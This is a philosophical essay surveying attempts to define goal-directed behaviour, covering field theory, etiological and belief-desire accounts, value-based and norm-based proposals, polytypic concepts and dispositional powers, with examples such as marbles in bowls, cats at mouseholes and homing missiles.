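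Babcock gives a more principled argument for counting the marble, based on Nagel's concession about Newton. If scientists discovered a law that predicted almost perfectly how microbes move towards food, the microbes would seem less mysterious and more mechanical. But they would behave just as before, so it would be strange to conclude that they had never been seeking food. Newton's laws made falling stones less mysterious in the same way, and according to Babcock, people then wrongly concluded that the stones were not goal-directed.

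The argument works against Nagel's reference to known laws. It is a weaker reason to count the marble as goal-directed, because an explanation can also show that an earlier classification was wrong. People who learn that a yellow stone is iron pyrites do not conclude that it is gold to a low degree. We need an account of what makes microbes goal-directed to decide whether falling stones resemble them or only seemed to.

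### Direction by a surrounding field

Babcock's account is field theory, which the biologist Daniel McShea first proposed. In *Upper-directed systems*, McShea (2012) argued that every seemingly goal-directed system consists of something that moves within a larger structure that directs it. He and Babcock call this structure a field. They use the word broadly enough to cover gravity, the sound around a ship, a chemical gradient and a mass of warm, moist air.

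McShea and Babcock (2024), in *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, explain persistence and plasticity by the size of the field that guides an object. A homing torpedo moves through the sound that spreads out from a ship. The torpedo is persistent because, if a current pushes it off course, it is still within the sound, which can guide it back. Since the sound surrounds the ship, the torpedo can start from many places, which makes it plastic. Dung beetles roll their balls of dung away from the pile in a straight line, using the Milky Way to correct their course. In a developing fruit fly, molecular gradients across the whole embryo guide the cells inside them. These gradients are inside the embryo but outside the cells, so McShea and Babcock say one must always specify what a field is external *to*.

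McShea (2016), in *Freedom and purpose in biology*, argued that goal-directed things are partly directed by a larger field and partly free, because local forces make them wander. Persistence and plasticity appear when direction and freedom are in balance. Babcock uses this idea to rank some simple cases. A falling rock has almost no freedom to leave its path, so it is barely goal-directed. A marble in a bowl has a little more freedom, because it can circle before it settles, and a torpedo has much more.

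McShea and Babcock later measured the degree of goal-directedness by the complexity of the arrangement, counting how many levels of structure are nested and how many such hierarchies work side by side. The marble has only one level, since it is a uniform object in a gravitational field. A beetle has many levels and separate systems for steering, finding mates, growing and regulating its body. This measure puts the marble at the bottom however big its bowl is. But it does not always agree with Babcock's ranking, because a falling rock is also a uniform object in a gravitational field and so should score the same as the marble.

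Field theory explains well why many goal-directed things need guidance from outside. A sunflower, for example, cannot follow the sun without light. But it is much less clear that the field supplies the goal. A light-seeker and a light-avoider can stand in the same light but have different goals, and the dung beetle could use the Milky Way just as well to walk towards the pile. In both cases, something inside the machine or the animal determines how it uses the field's guidance.

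The laws of nature allow a machine to turn either towards a light or away from it, and the machine's construction determines which it does. But those laws fix the direction in which gravity pulls a marble, and no rearrangement of the glass would make the marble use gravity to climb the side of the bowl. This looks like a difference in kind rather than degree, and it is close to the difference Nagel tried to capture with the Watt governor.

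### What accepting the marble costs

If the marble has a goal, so do many other things. McShea and Babcock accept that a hurricane is goal-directed, because it restores itself after disturbances as long as warm, moist air is rising around it. Babcock extends the idea to minerals, arguing that hardness can be a function of rocks on a beach because the harder ones last longer when waves grind them together.

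Nagel would have said that the concept had become superfluous, but that does not follow if the degrees are informative. Thermometers are useful even though everything has a temperature. The theory also excludes some things. McShea and Babcock deny that a thrown ball is persistent, because it does not return to its original path after a gust of wind. They also deny that an old mechanical watch is goal-directed, because, unlike a modern watch that gets the time from a phone, it does not correct itself when it runs slow.

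These exclusions depend on which outcome one considers. The thrown ball does not return to its path, but it reaches the ground with or without the gust. The old watch does not keep returning to the right time, but if nobody winds it, it will stop whether it has been running fast or slow. Someone who accepts that the marble is directed at the bottom of the bowl has little reason to deny that the ball is directed at the ground and the watch at stopping. Taylor's 1950 objection, that almost any process that ends would count as having reached a goal, then applies again.

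Accepting the marble as goal-directed also means attributing extra goals to things that already have them. Suppose a river is carrying a swimmer towards a weir while she struggles to reach the bank. The current surrounds her, carries her towards the weir from wherever she fell in, and goes on doing so if a branch knocks her sideways. If this makes the marble directed at the bottom of its bowl, it should also make the swimmer directed at the weir, which she is trying to avoid. McShea and Babcock could say that the river directs her body while processes in her brain direct her movements, and that we must specify which level we mean. But most people would say that only the bank is *her* goal, and a theory that treats both kinds of direction alike has to explain why.

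## Definitions that look to past effects, desires or norms

A swimmer struggles towards the bank while the river carries her towards a weir. Her movements and the current do not seem enough to explain why the bank is her goal. But swimming has got her out of rivers before, she wants to reach the bank, and reaching it would be good for her. Philosophers have based definitions on each of these facts, and some of these definitions handle the hard cases much better than those based on feedback, plasticity or organization.

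### Behaviour that occurs because of its effects

Scheffler, who had used examples of a dog and a cat against Braithwaite, suggested that an animal's behaviour can have a goal because the animal learned the behaviour through its results. Suppose a baby at first cries only when something hurts, and its mother comes. If her coming makes the baby cry more often, and it later cries when nothing hurts, it is now crying in order to bring her. This explanation refers only to earlier cries and what followed them, so it involves no backward causation.

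A definition based on learning handles most of the cases that were problems for the earlier definitions. A cat may crouch at an empty hole because crouching at other holes has led to mice, and a dog may paw at a door that never opens because pawing has opened doors before. Cream is not the goal of the cat's crouching, because the cat did not learn to crouch by finding cream. Killing is the goal of the strikes made by Ehring's bird of prey, which wounds far more often than it kills, if its occasional kills have fed it and kept it striking. A marble's rolling to the bottom of a bowl is not goal-directed, because the marble has learned nothing and a new one rolls the same way.

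But much goal-directed behaviour is not learned in this way. A newly hatched cuttlefish strikes at the first suitable prey it sees. The rat that swims to its food when somebody floods the maze has never got food by swimming there. A defender can reply that the rat learned to go to the food box by whatever movements, including swimming. This is plausible, but it means that the rat learned more than a series of successful movements. It probably has some grasp of where the food is, in which case the explanation relies on an inner representation as well as on past results.

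Larry Wright, who had distinguished the goal of the plankton's movements from their function, proposed a more general formula. Koons (1998), in *Teleology as Higher-Order Causation*, also finds it in the work of Charles Taylor (not the Richard Taylor of 1950). Behaviour *B* occurs for the sake of *G* if and only if

1. *B* tends to bring about *G*, and
2. *B* occurs because it tends to bring about *G*.

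Perry had required something very similar in 1917. The formula does not specify how the tendency produces the behaviour. Learning is one way and natural selection is another, so the formula covers the young cuttlefish. It can also cover the thermostat, since somebody installed a device that turns on the furnace in cold weather because such devices keep rooms warm.

Koons calls this higher-order causation, because the causal link between *B* and *G* is itself one of the causes of *B*. The philosopher Ruth Millikan could not see how a link that holds now could cause something that is already happening. She thought the formula made sense only if it referred to the past, so that this instance of *B* occurs because earlier instances brought about *G*. Wright rejected the change, and Koons defends him. He argues that the tendency of one kind of thing to cause another is a timeless fact, not a present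 event, and that such facts can help explain what happens.

Timeless facts can help explain events, as when we say that a bridge fell because steel weakens in a fire. But it is hard to see how the fact that crouching leads to mice could affect a cat except through the experience of the cat or its ancestors. Millikan's version is therefore easier to apply to animals. Its drawback is that behavior doesn't count as goal-directed until behavior of that kind has worked. Koons makes this objection about functions, pointing out that a new adaptation would have no function when it first appeared, and that the sightless eyes of cave fish would still have the function of seeing. The point about new adaptations also applies to goals, since the first animal to try a new way of getting food would not count as trying to get food.

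Goals that nobody can reach are a problem for both versions. The search for Vulcan is the easier case. Le Verrier had earlier used irregularities in the motion of Uranus to calculate the position of an unknown planet, and astronomers found Neptune close to that position in 1846. That success helps to explain why people used his method again. People who tried to square the circle also had earlier successes to encourage them, because the ancient Greeks knew how to construct a square equal in area to any given polygon. These successes explain why people thought the circle worth trying, but not why squaring it was the goal, because no construction with straightedge and compasses tends to produce a square of the same area as a given circle.

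Wright's formula excludes the marble, which rolls because of gravity and would do so whatever its rolling led to. However, Koons describes other inanimate things that satisfy the formula. Ice in a crack in a rock may hold the crack open. If the crack closed, the ice would have no room, so the ice is there partly because ice keeps cracks open. According to the formula, the ice is therefore there for the sake of keeping the crack open. Similarly, fast-flowing water can keep silt out of its channel, and it flows fast because the channel is clear. Millikan's reference to the past does not exclude the ice, because yesterday's ice kept the crack open for today's.

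Wright's account is fully reductive as it stands, since it uses only the ideas of tending to cause something and occurring because of something. A defender could rule out the ice by requiring the tendency to work through learning, natural selection or design, but the definition would then include a list of approved causes, one of which, design, already involves purpose.

### Wanting as the model

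Richard Taylor held in 1950 that behaviour is purposeful if the agent desires some outcome and behaves in a way that it believes will bring that outcome about. He used both "desire" and "belief" broadly. If a chair collapses under a man, Taylor said, we can say that the man believed it would hold him, even if he had never thought about the chair.

This account gives the right answer in all four kinds of case. People can want a pin that is not there or the square of a circle. The cat may want cream as much as it wants a mouse, but it does not believe that crouching at a hole will bring cream. The marble wants nothing. The account also explains the lottery player's purchase, which depended on her belief that the ticket could win.

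A definition based on desire must also specify how the desire is connected to the behaviour. A woman may want to wake her husband, believe that coughing would wake him, and then cough because she has a cold. Ducasse had ruled out such cases by requiring that the agent act *because of* the belief and desire. In 1973 the philosopher Donald Davidson showed that this is not enough. He imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope and knows that he could do this by letting go. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His belief and desire cause the movement that would satisfy the desire, yet he does not loosen his grip in order to drop the man. To exclude this case, the definition must require that belief and desire cause the behaviour in the right way. Explaining "the right way" as guiding the behaviour towards its goal would be circular.

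Defining goals by desires may introduce another circle. If wanting food is being in a state that makes an animal seek food, then we are explaining goals by desires and desires by goals. Ducasse's suggestion that desires might be nerve currents avoids this, but leaves open which nerve currents are desires. Taylor's account is therefore not reductive as it stands. It also excludes kidneys, torpedoes and anything else without desires, even in a broad sense.

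Woodfield tried to include processes that don't involve literal wanting. Okasha explains that, for Woodfield, our core concept of a goal involves wanting something, but a broader concept applies to any process whose inner cause is suitably analogous to wanting. One might say, for example, that low leptin in a hungry rat resembles a desire because it drives the animal to look for food and lets it rest after it has eaten. A thermostat's setting also resembles a desire, though less closely. This would explain why people disagree about whether thermostats have goals but hardly ever about whether woodpeckers do.

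Nagel objected that the analogy fails for a tadpole growing into a frog, though later experiments make it somewhat less strained. When biologists displaced the eyes and jaws of tadpoles, in many of the animals they returned to roughly normal positions as the tadpoles became frogs. But this growth resembles wanting in that it compensates for disturbances, which Nagel's own definition already describes without mentioning desire. If the analogy requires only compensation, it adds nothing to that definition and again counts the marble as goal-directed. If it requires more, such as a thought of the frog, it excludes the tadpole.

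Woodfield's account handles missing objects and failures when the agent is a person, because it then gives the same results as Taylor's. It has difficulty with everything else, because the word "suitably" leaves open which processes count. It is not a reductive definition, and even its core would be one only if somebody could define wanting independently.

### Behaviour that does some good

Bedau thinks the marble is not goal-directed because its behavior lacks value. A woodpecker benefits from finding grubs, and factory owners benefit from an engine that runs at a steady speed, but nothing need benefit when a marble returns to the bottom of a bowl. He supports this with two variations in which something does benefit. In the first, a creature has an organ like a marble in a bowl, which helps it keep its balance. In the second, people put a marble in a bowl on a flat surface to measure how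 stable the surface is. The marble moves exactly as before in both cases, but it now has a function, and Bedau considers it part of a goal-directed system consisting of the creature, or of the people and their instrument.

The creature and the people are needed because they benefit. Bedau argues that a complicated larger system is not enough, because a solar system with many planets, moons and rings could contain a simple equilibrium system without either having a goal.

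Bedau calls something "good for" a thing if it promotes the thing's own interests, whatever anybody else thinks of that thing. Water is good for a plant, which can do well or badly even though it presumably has no feelings about water. A whirlpool in a draining bath also needs water to continue, but Bedau denies that the water is good for it, because a whirlpool cannot be better or worse off.

The appeal to value also distinguishes damaged kidneys from a fever, which Nagel's definition could not do. Holding the blood at 93% water does the animal no good, so that is not a goal, but a higher temperature can be one because it often helps to fight an infection.

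But benefit alone is not enough, since someone who has bet on the marble's return to the bottom benefits from it without giving the marble a goal. Bedau can accept this because he offers value as a necessary condition, not a sufficient one. Elsewhere, Koons reports, he distinguished three ways value might enter the definition of a function. In the weakest, a thing has some effect and the effect is good. A stronger version adds Wright's condition that the thing is there because it has that effect. In the strongest, the thing is there partly because the effect is good.

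Wright's condition, applied to goals, excludes the bet, since the marble would have rolled back without it. The value condition excludes the ice in the crack, because ice has no welfare. Koons takes a further argument for combining the two conditions from the philosopher Alvin Plantinga. In Plantinga's example, a regime spreads a gene that nearly blinds members of a persecuted minority, and kills those who can see well. People now carry the gene because it damages sight, so it meets Wright's condition. It would still be odd to say that the gene is for damaging sight, and the obvious reason is that the damage is bad for its carriers.

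Harmful goals are harder for a value-based theory to explain. Rats that could either eat or press a lever for electrical stimulation of the brain have starved because they kept pressing the lever. Pressing did them no good, but they were surely doing it to get the stimulation. Bedau allows that a system can be goal-directed without producing any actual value if an appropriate person believed or intended that it would. This covers someone who smokes to calm their nerves, and people who tried to square the circle because they thought it worth doing, but it does not obviously cover the rats. Value also does little to distinguish between goals that fit the same behaviour, because pouncing on a mouse, killing it and eating it are all good for a hungry cat, and having one mouse fewer in the house is good for the owner.

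Whether Bedau's account is reductive depends on what interests are. He does not use the word "goal" in explaining them, but many philosophers since Aristotle have explained a thing's good by its natural end. Combining that explanation with Bedau's would be circular. Bedau replies that other theories of value are available, and that a circle of connected concepts can still be informative. He is right about the second point, but a circular account would not be the kind of definition that Braithwaite and Nagel wanted. Bedau also concedes that his suggestion may mean giving up on a purely descriptive account.

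Koons tries to keep both value and the reductive aim by explaining welfare in terms of causes. An organism has many features that are there because of their effects, and most of these effects support one another. A heart that pumps well makes the lungs, liver and muscles more likely to work well too. For Koons, a thing can fare well or badly if its functions form a mostly harmonious whole and it exists partly because of that harmony. Ice in a crack has at most one such function, so it cannot fare well or badly. A parasite inside an animal has its own harmonious set of functions, which conflicts with the animal's.

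Koons needs a special clause for emergencies. A badly injured body, for example, slows its metabolism, and this response can succeed only when many other functions have already failed. His proposal also explains value by how the parts of a system support one another. This is a fact about organization, and Bedau had argued that such facts could not supply what definitions of goal-directedness were missing.

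### Mistakes and markers

Behaviour can go wrong without harming anyone, as when a fly visits a flower that smells of meat. Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025), in *Mistakes in action*, argue that the possibility of going right or wrong is integral to goal-directedness. They start from Nagel's account of functions, in which a part's function depends on a goal of the whole system. They add that the system acts on things in its environment and that its actions have to be accurate, effective and well timed. They hold that biologists can observe and test whether an action meets these standards.

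Their main example is blood clotting. Platelets, tiny cell fragments in the blood, start a clot when a vessel is cut. The clot must form only at the wound, and it must be large enough to stop the bleeding without being too large. Platelets cannot detect an injury directly. They respond to a short, repeated sequence of three amino acids in collagen, a protein exposed to the blood when a vessel tears. Hill and colleagues call this sequence a marker for the injury. Markers also end behaviour, such as eating. Nutrients can take hours to reach the tissues, so an animal that ate until its tissues had enough would eat far too much. The stretching of its stomach is one of the signals that stop it sooner.

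Because an organism responds to the marker, it can respond when the thing marked is absent. The same sequence of amino acids on a fatty deposit inside an artery can start a clot where there is no wound, and the clot may block the artery. This helps explain how behavior can be directed at a goal whose object does not exist. A defender of the feedback definition could not say what connects the smell in an empty hole with an absent mouse. According to Hill and colleagues, a marker is systematically associated with what it marks, and the organism could use it to reach its goal. The smell of mice is associated with mice in general, so the cat at the empty hole has responded correctly to a marker that happened to be misleading.

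The idea also suggests that the animal that snaps at both flies and bark is making a mistake when it snaps at bark, because being small and dark is a marker for flies, which feed it. This answer is more definite than Bennett's, since he allowed that nothing might settle the matter. There is no right or wrong time for the marble to roll.

But the account gets these results by assuming the goals. It classifies clotting on a fatty deposit as a mistake because the goal of clotting is to prevent dangerous loss of blood. Somebody who did not already know this would see platelets that form clots in two kinds of place, and could not tell from the chemistry which clots are mistakes. Hill and colleagues emphasize that a very different sequence might serve equally well as a marker, while a slightly different one might be fatal. We can identify the mistakes because one kind of clot keeps the animal alive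 and the other can kill it. Hill and colleagues start from the fact that organisms have survival goals, and they use the word "goal" in their definition of a marker. They are trying to describe goal-directedness well enough for biologists to look for its mechanisms, which does not require a reductive definition.

### Norms from self-maintenance

Barandiaran and Rama try to explain where such standards come from. A living thing has to keep producing the parts and processes on which its own existence depends. Its liver and lungs would fail if its heart stopped pumping, so the heart is supposed to pump. They extend this idea to behaviour. A habit grows stronger when an animal acts on it, much as a river deepens the bed that channels it. They compare a single habit, which is only a loop of this kind, to a parasite. But an animal has a web of habits that depend on one another, and its actions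 can help to preserve the web or damage it. As in Koons's account, mutual support among many parts distinguishes an animal from a channel that keeps itself clear.

They think of a goal as something like an attractor, a state towards which a system tends from a range of starting points. The bottom of the bowl is an attractor for the marble. But they deny that every attractor is a goal. If it were, whatever state an animal ended up in would be its goal, so it could never fail, and the main goal of every living thing would be to die. Their further requirements concern the whole course of an action:

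- **Initiation.** The goal must shape the action from the start. Someone who finds a 50-euro note while out walking was not walking in order to find it, although they do bend down in order to pick it up.
- **Modulation.** The agent must be able to compensate for small disturbances, such as stones on the path, and to switch to another method if something blocks the way.
- **Termination.** Success must lead on to something else. After a failure, the agent must try again in a way that is sensitive to the goal, or give up and turn to another goal that makes sense in the light of the failure.

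None of this requires the agent ever to succeed. Barandiaran and Rama mention a bird that still migrates to a breeding ground ruined by climate change, and a musician who practises hoping to play in a hall that no longer exists. In both cases the goal continues to organize the agent's behaviour, although the agent cannot reach it.

Their account of error also helps with behaviour that fits several goals. In a well-known experiment, an adult hides a toy at place A several times, and a baby of 8 to 12 months finds it there each time. The adult then hides the toy at place B while the baby watches. After a few seconds, the baby often reaches for A again. That reach, taken alone, suggests that the baby's goal is to reach A. Barandiaran and Rama say that the goal is still the toy, and that the baby has failed to coordinate a lower goal, searching at A, with the higher one. Some evidence supports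 them, since babies who stand up when the toy is at B do significantly better than babies who sit. Standing up is unlikely to have given them a new goal, so a practised movement seems to have been interfering.

The requirement of a meaningful ending excludes the marble, which stays at the bottom. It also excludes a robot that halts after completing its task, because success and failure make no difference to it. Some of the other exclusions are more doubtful. Barandiaran and Rama distinguish goal-directed repetition, such as knocking several times on a door, from blind repetition, such as a shocked soldier repeatedly pulling the trigger of an empty machine-gun. Many people would say the soldier is still trying to fire. A dog that paws at a closed door all night in the same way could belong in either group. To decide, we would have to know whether its pawing is still sensitive to the goal of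 getting out, which is what we wanted to use the definition to find out.

One could turn these requirements into a reductive definition by replacing "goal" with "an attractor that disappears once the system has reached it". A drink removes thirst, but the bottom of the bowl still attracts the marble after it arrives, so the definition would exclude the marble without using any word for purpose. It would also wrongly exclude the kidneys and muscles that keep the blood at about 90% water, because that task never ends.

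## Whether the failures show that "goal" has no definitional core

The definition of a goal as an attractor that disappears once the system reaches it excluded the marble, but it also excluded the kidneys. Since 1943 every proposal has met some such case. One could conclude that the search was hopeless from the start because "goal" has no definitional core, meaning a condition, or set of conditions, that all and only goal-directed things satisfy. The argument for this is short:

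1. Every definition of goal-directedness that anyone has proposed faces counterexamples.
2. If "goal" had a definitional core, somebody would have found a definition without counterexamples by now.
3. Therefore "goal" has no definitional core.

Step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2, but there are good reasons to doubt both of them.

### Doubts about the argument

Tugby finds it difficult to say whether the counterexamples support firm conclusions, because they rely on people's intuitions about what falls under a concept. The marble is the most disputed example. McShea and Babcock accept that it is goal-directed to a low degree, and if they are right, it is not a counterexample. Other examples are less open to dispute. Hardly anyone would deny that a person can look for a pin that is not there, so a definition that requires signals from the pin is wrong.

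Step 1 also treats different kinds of fault as the same. Richard Taylor's 1950 analysis, in terms of belief and desire, gives the right result for the pin, the cat and the marble. But it leaves out kidneys and torpedoes, and it might explain goals by desires and desires by goals. Someone who thinks that kidneys have functions but not goals could accept Taylor's conditions and give up on a reductive definition. A non-reductive definition may still pick out something that all goal-directed things share.

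As for step 2, a concept can have a core that takes a long time to find. Mathematicians used continuous functions in the late seventeenth century, but they had no exact definition of continuity until Bernard Bolzano published one in 1817. The main search for a definition of goals lasted about 35 years, and its failures were only part of the reason it ended. According to Garson, philosophers of biology lost interest in the early 1970s partly because of the theory's shortcomings and partly because evolutionary questions had come to dominate their field. Okasha adds that cybernetics had lost its prominence. He also thinks that philosophers who wanted to analyse the language of science turned to functions because biologists talk about them constantly and about goals much less.

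Most of the failed definitions also assumed that what a system does or would do settles what its goal is, so a long run of similar failures may prove less than it seems to. As an invented example, suppose someone gives a 25% chance to "goal" having a core in behaviour, 25% to a core elsewhere and 50% to no core. If the failures rule out a core in behaviour completely, the other two possibilities remain in the proportion 25 to 50, so the chance of a core falls from a half to a third.

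Three of the main difficulties may have a single source. The missing pin, the door that never opens, and the cat that would take either a mouse or cream all cause trouble because the definitions identify a goal by what the behaviour reaches or would reach. A definition that identified the goal by something other than success could deal with all three. Okasha similarly thinks the basic problem is that a process's actual behaviour does not determine its goal, and he would rather appeal directly to factors inside the system than to hypothetical behaviour.

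This is only a weak reason to expect a core. "Something that fixes the goal apart from success" describes a role without saying what fills it. A switch position may fill it in a thermostat, a brain state in a cat, and a thought in an astronomer. These may have nothing in common except the role, and the description of the role already contains the word "goal". The marble is a separate problem, because the shape of the bowl fixes where the marble would settle even if somebody catches it on the way down.

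### Three different conclusions

People who give up on defining goals may have any of three conclusions in mind:

- **No reductive definition.** Nobody can state necessary and sufficient conditions for goal-directedness without using "goal", "purpose" or an equivalent.
- **No common core.** No condition, however anyone describes it, belongs to all goal-directed things and to nothing else.
- **No objective fact.** Whether something has a goal depends on how people see it.

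If there is no common core, there is no correct reductive definition, since the conditions in the definition would be the core. But there could be a common core without a reductive definition. The philosopher G. E. Moore held in 1903 that nobody can define "yellow" in simpler terms, although yellow things have something in common.

The lack of a common core would not make goals subjective. Wittgenstein thought that games have no single feature in common, but it is still a fact that chess is a game and a landslide is not. Subjectivity would not rule out a definition either. Which clothes are fashionable depends entirely on people's reactions, and one can define fashionable clothes by those reactions.

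Most of the critics did not conclude that goals have no common core. Taylor, Scheffler, Woodfield and Bedau rejected particular definitions, and each suggested something else that might explain goals. Taylor proposed belief and desire, Scheffler learning, Woodfield likeness to wanting, and Bedau value. Tugby doubts that a reductive definition is possible but thinks that goals are real. Okasha comes closest to denying both a common core and an objective fact about goals, but only conditionally. He thinks that if goal-directed processes turn out to share no internal mechanism, we should deny that they form a natural kind, a class that exists in nature whether or not anyone recognizes it.

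According to Garson, Wimsatt and others object that the facts leave the goal of a self-regulating system open, so somebody has to choose it arbitrarily. Garson replies that the definition of a goal and basic physiology are enough to show that one goal of the body is to keep the blood at about 90% water. His example needs correcting, because the body mainly regulates the concentration of salts in the blood. But physiologists discovered this by experiment, which supports his view that the goal is not a matter of choice.

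### A polytypic concept

One way to do without a common core is to treat "goal-directed" as a polytypic concept, whose instances share many of the features on a list, though no single feature has to belong to all of them. The term comes from the philosopher of biology Morton Beckner, whose book *The Biological Way of Thought* (1959) includes the chapter *Organization and Organismic Biology*.

Medicine has concepts of this kind. Under criteria that American rheumatologists published in 1982, a patient counted as having lupus, for research purposes, if they had at least four of eleven signs. The signs included a rash across the cheeks, arthritis and a kidney disorder. Two patients could both meet the criteria without sharing any signs.

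The table applies the same idea to goals, using six features from the definitions. The alchemist is looking for the philosopher's stone, a substance that would turn lead into gold, and the missile is chasing a real aircraft.

| Case | Feedback | Plasticity | Persistence | Inner representation | Benefit | Selection or learning | Features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homing missile | yes | yes | yes | ? | yes | no | 4–5 |
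| Thermostat | yes | yes | yes | ? | yes | no | 4–5 |
| Marble in a bowl | no | yes | yes | no | no | no | 2 |
| Tadpole becoming a frog | ? | yes | yes | ? | yes | yes | 4–6 |
| Alchemist | no | no | no | yes | yes | no | 2 |
| Cat at an empty hole | no | yes | yes | ? | yes | yes | 4–5 |

The entries depend on how one reads the features. Here, feedback must operate during the behaviour and concern the remaining distance to the goal, as the 1943 definition required. Plasticity and persistence mean that, in circumstances the laws of nature allow, the system *would* reach the outcome from different starting points and despite disturbances. The cat has both because it would catch a mouse if one came out, but the alchemist has neither because no amount of work with furnaces and flasks could produce the stone. Benefit means that reaching the outcome would be good for the system or its users.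 The selection or learning column records whether earlier successes in reaching the same outcome help explain the behaviour. A question mark means the answer is disputed or unknown.

Suppose the rule were that anything with at least four of the six features is goal-directed. Any two goal-directed things would then share at least two features, but no feature would have to belong to all of them. The rule gives the usual verdict on the missile, the thermostat, the tadpole, the cat and the marble. It would even be a reductive definition if someone could define each feature without mentioning goals. Anyone who calls the concept polytypic and denies that it has a core must therefore mean either that no exact rule fits or that such a rule only lists features without explaining why they belong together.

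A polytypic account makes two testable predictions. People should be confident about things with most of the features and hesitate over things with only a few. The features should also tend to occur together in nature, or it would be hard to see why one word covers them. Six cases, chosen because philosophers argue about them, cannot show whether the features occur together, but they count against the prediction about confidence. The marble and the alchemist have two features each, yet nearly everyone is sure that the alchemist has a goal, and most people are fairly sure that the marble does not.

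The obvious repair is to give some features more weight. If inner representation counts for three points and every other feature for one, the alchemist scores 4 and the marble 2. A bet on the marble would add a benefit and raise its score to 3, so the threshold would have to be 4 to exclude it. The missile, the thermostat, the tadpole and the cat all reach 4 even if none of them represents anything. But these weights were chosen to fit these cases, so they would be evidence for the account only if they also classified other cases correctly, such as the starving rats that kept pressing a lever for brain stimulation.

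The strongest evidence against the polytypic account would be a feature that all goal-directed things have and nothing else has. Two columns of the table, benefit and inner representation, could be that feature. Benefit separates the marble from the other five cases, but it fails elsewhere, because the rats had a goal that did them no good and the marble in the bet has a benefit without a goal. Inner representation would separate the marble from the other five if every question mark in its column became a "yes".

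Okasha considers an inner representation of the goal-state the most promising candidate for a common feature. He prefers it to Mayr's idea of a genetic program, which he thinks fits poorly with modern biology because gene activity often depends on environmental triggers. Representation also easily explains why deliberate human action belongs with the other cases, since a conscious thought of a goal is one kind of representation. Okasha does not require the representation to be conscious, because cognitive scientists already explain much of what the brain does by unconscious representations. But he concedes that the tadpole is a difficult case, since including it would probably mean saying that its genes represent the adult frog, which is more controversial than saying that a brain represents a mouse.

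The proposal that inner representation is the core of "goal" depends on what "represents" means. If the word is defined strictly, the thermostat and the tadpole represent nothing, so inner representation can be the core only if they have no goals. If it is defined loosely, both may represent their goal-states, but so may a doorstop, because it fixes where a door comes to rest. The proposal needs a definition that includes the tadpole's genes, excludes the doorstop, and can be justified without already knowing whether the tadpole or the doorstop has a goal.

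Lupus also shows that something identified by a polytypic list can still have a core. Its signs vary from patient to patient, but they have a common source, an immune system that attacks the body's own tissues. Plasticity, persistence and the other features could likewise be signs by which people recognize goals, with a common source distinct from the signs themselves. The variety in the table therefore does not establish that "goal" has no core.

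### Two concepts under one word

If representing a goal is almost enough by itself to make the alchemist goal-directed, then a thing can qualify either by behaving in a suitably flexible way or by having a goal in mind. Perhaps the word "goal" stands for two concepts, and it was a mistake to look for one definition of both.

Scientists who study animal minds use "goal-directed" in a narrower sense than Nagel and Mayr did. Okasha's example is an insect flying towards a light. Nagel and Mayr would have called its flight goal-directed, but these scientists treat it as an instinct rather than goal-directed behaviour, which by their definition must come from something like a belief and a desire.

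The psychologist Anthony Dickinson proposed two tests for the narrower sense. In one, a rat learns to press a lever for a reward, and the experimenter then uses conditioning to make the reward unattractive. If the rat keeps pressing, its behaviour is only a habit. The other test is whether the rat can learn that a different action now produces the reward. Okasha thinks this second test is too strict, because an animal could act on beliefs and desires without being able to learn what its actions cause.

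The hunting spider *Portia* shows how one of the two concepts can apply without the other. It makes detours around obstacles to reach its prey, even when it has to lose sight of the prey on the way, and it seems to study the ground before it sets out. Experiments have shown that it chooses its direction at each moment by a simple rule about horizontal lines in its field of view, although the behavior looks like planning. Its hunting is plastic and persistent, so it is goal-directed in Nagel's sense, but the detour gives no reason to think that the spider has a plan in mind.

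The distinction removes some of the counterexamples. If Nagel's definition covers only behavioural directedness, the alchemist is not a counterexample, because he has a goal in the other sense. Okasha also separates deliberate human action from the other cases because plasticity and persistence do not describe it very well. People often pursue something briefly and then give up or turn to something else. He suspects that philosophers included human action because it comes from a conscious thought of a goal, not because it resembles the regulation of body temperature.

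But the distinction answers only some of the objections to the behavioural definitions. A homing missile that follows a decoy has no goal in mind, yet most people would say that its goal was to hit the aircraft. The marble still meets the conditions of plasticity and persistence. A definition of behavioural directedness therefore has to deal with failure and the marble, even if it can ignore the alchemist.

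It is also doubtful that "goal" has two separate meanings. Using a word once for two separate meanings usually sounds like a joke, as in "she caught a train and a cold", but it sounds normal to say that the missile and a fighter pilot were both trying to reach the same aircraft. This test is rough, since it may miss two closely related meanings. Mayr took a middle position: he reserved "purposive" for behaviour that comes from a mental representation of a goal, but treated such behaviour as one kind of goal-directed behaviour, alongside the kind he called teleonomic.

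McShea and Babcock reject a sharp division between human intentions and everything else. They observe that even a simple intention, such as clearing pine cones from a front yard, persists through distractions and competes with other wants. They describe wants as brain states that, unlike neutral thoughts, push an animal towards an action, and they think many animals have them. On their theory, a surrounding field guides a human intention just as it guides a developing embryo or a marble, though it acts through more levels than it does with the marble. If McShea and Babcock are right, goal-directed things do have a common core, but the marble must then count as goal-directed too.

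### A property that cannot be reduced

Tugby keeps a common core but gives up the reductive definition. He treats goal-directedness as a kind of power, and one version of his proposal uses Kroll's 2017 theory of dispositions. For Kroll, a sugar lump's solubility is a state directed at the end that the lump dissolves when it is in water. Putting the lump in water starts a process directed at the same end, and the lump will dissolve unless something interrupts the process. Kroll does not explain "directed at" in simpler terms.

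On this theory every disposition, including an electron's charge, is directed at something. Tugby reserves the term "goal-directed" for the powers of complex systems that are plastic and persistent. The missile that follows a decoy then has a goal because it has a power directed at destroying its target, and the decoy interrupts the process. The theory leads us to expect such failures, since any power may go unfulfilled.

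An obvious objection is that this names the problem without solving it. In a play by Molière, a candidate for a medical degree explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", which only means a power to put people to sleep. Similarly, someone who asks what makes the dog's pawing directed at leaving may learn little from hearing that the dog has a power directed at leaving. Tugby reports a similar complaint from Manley and Wasserman, who think Kroll's directedness is no easier to understand than a disposition.

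Even the candidate's answer has some content, since it implies that people fall asleep because of the opium and not because they expect to. Tugby's account also makes a substantial claim, because it locates the goal in the system as it is now and so rejects accounts that locate it in the system's history, its designer's intentions or an observer's interpretation. But it leaves open which of a system's powers determines its goal. The cat at the mousehole can catch mice and can also drink cream. Tugby distinguishes active goal-directedness, such as that of a missile in flight, from latent goal-directedness, such as that of a missile still in its holding bay, so he could say that only the power to catch mice is active while the cat crouches. That seems right, but the account provides no way to tell which power is active except to plug the hole or move the cream and see what the cat does.

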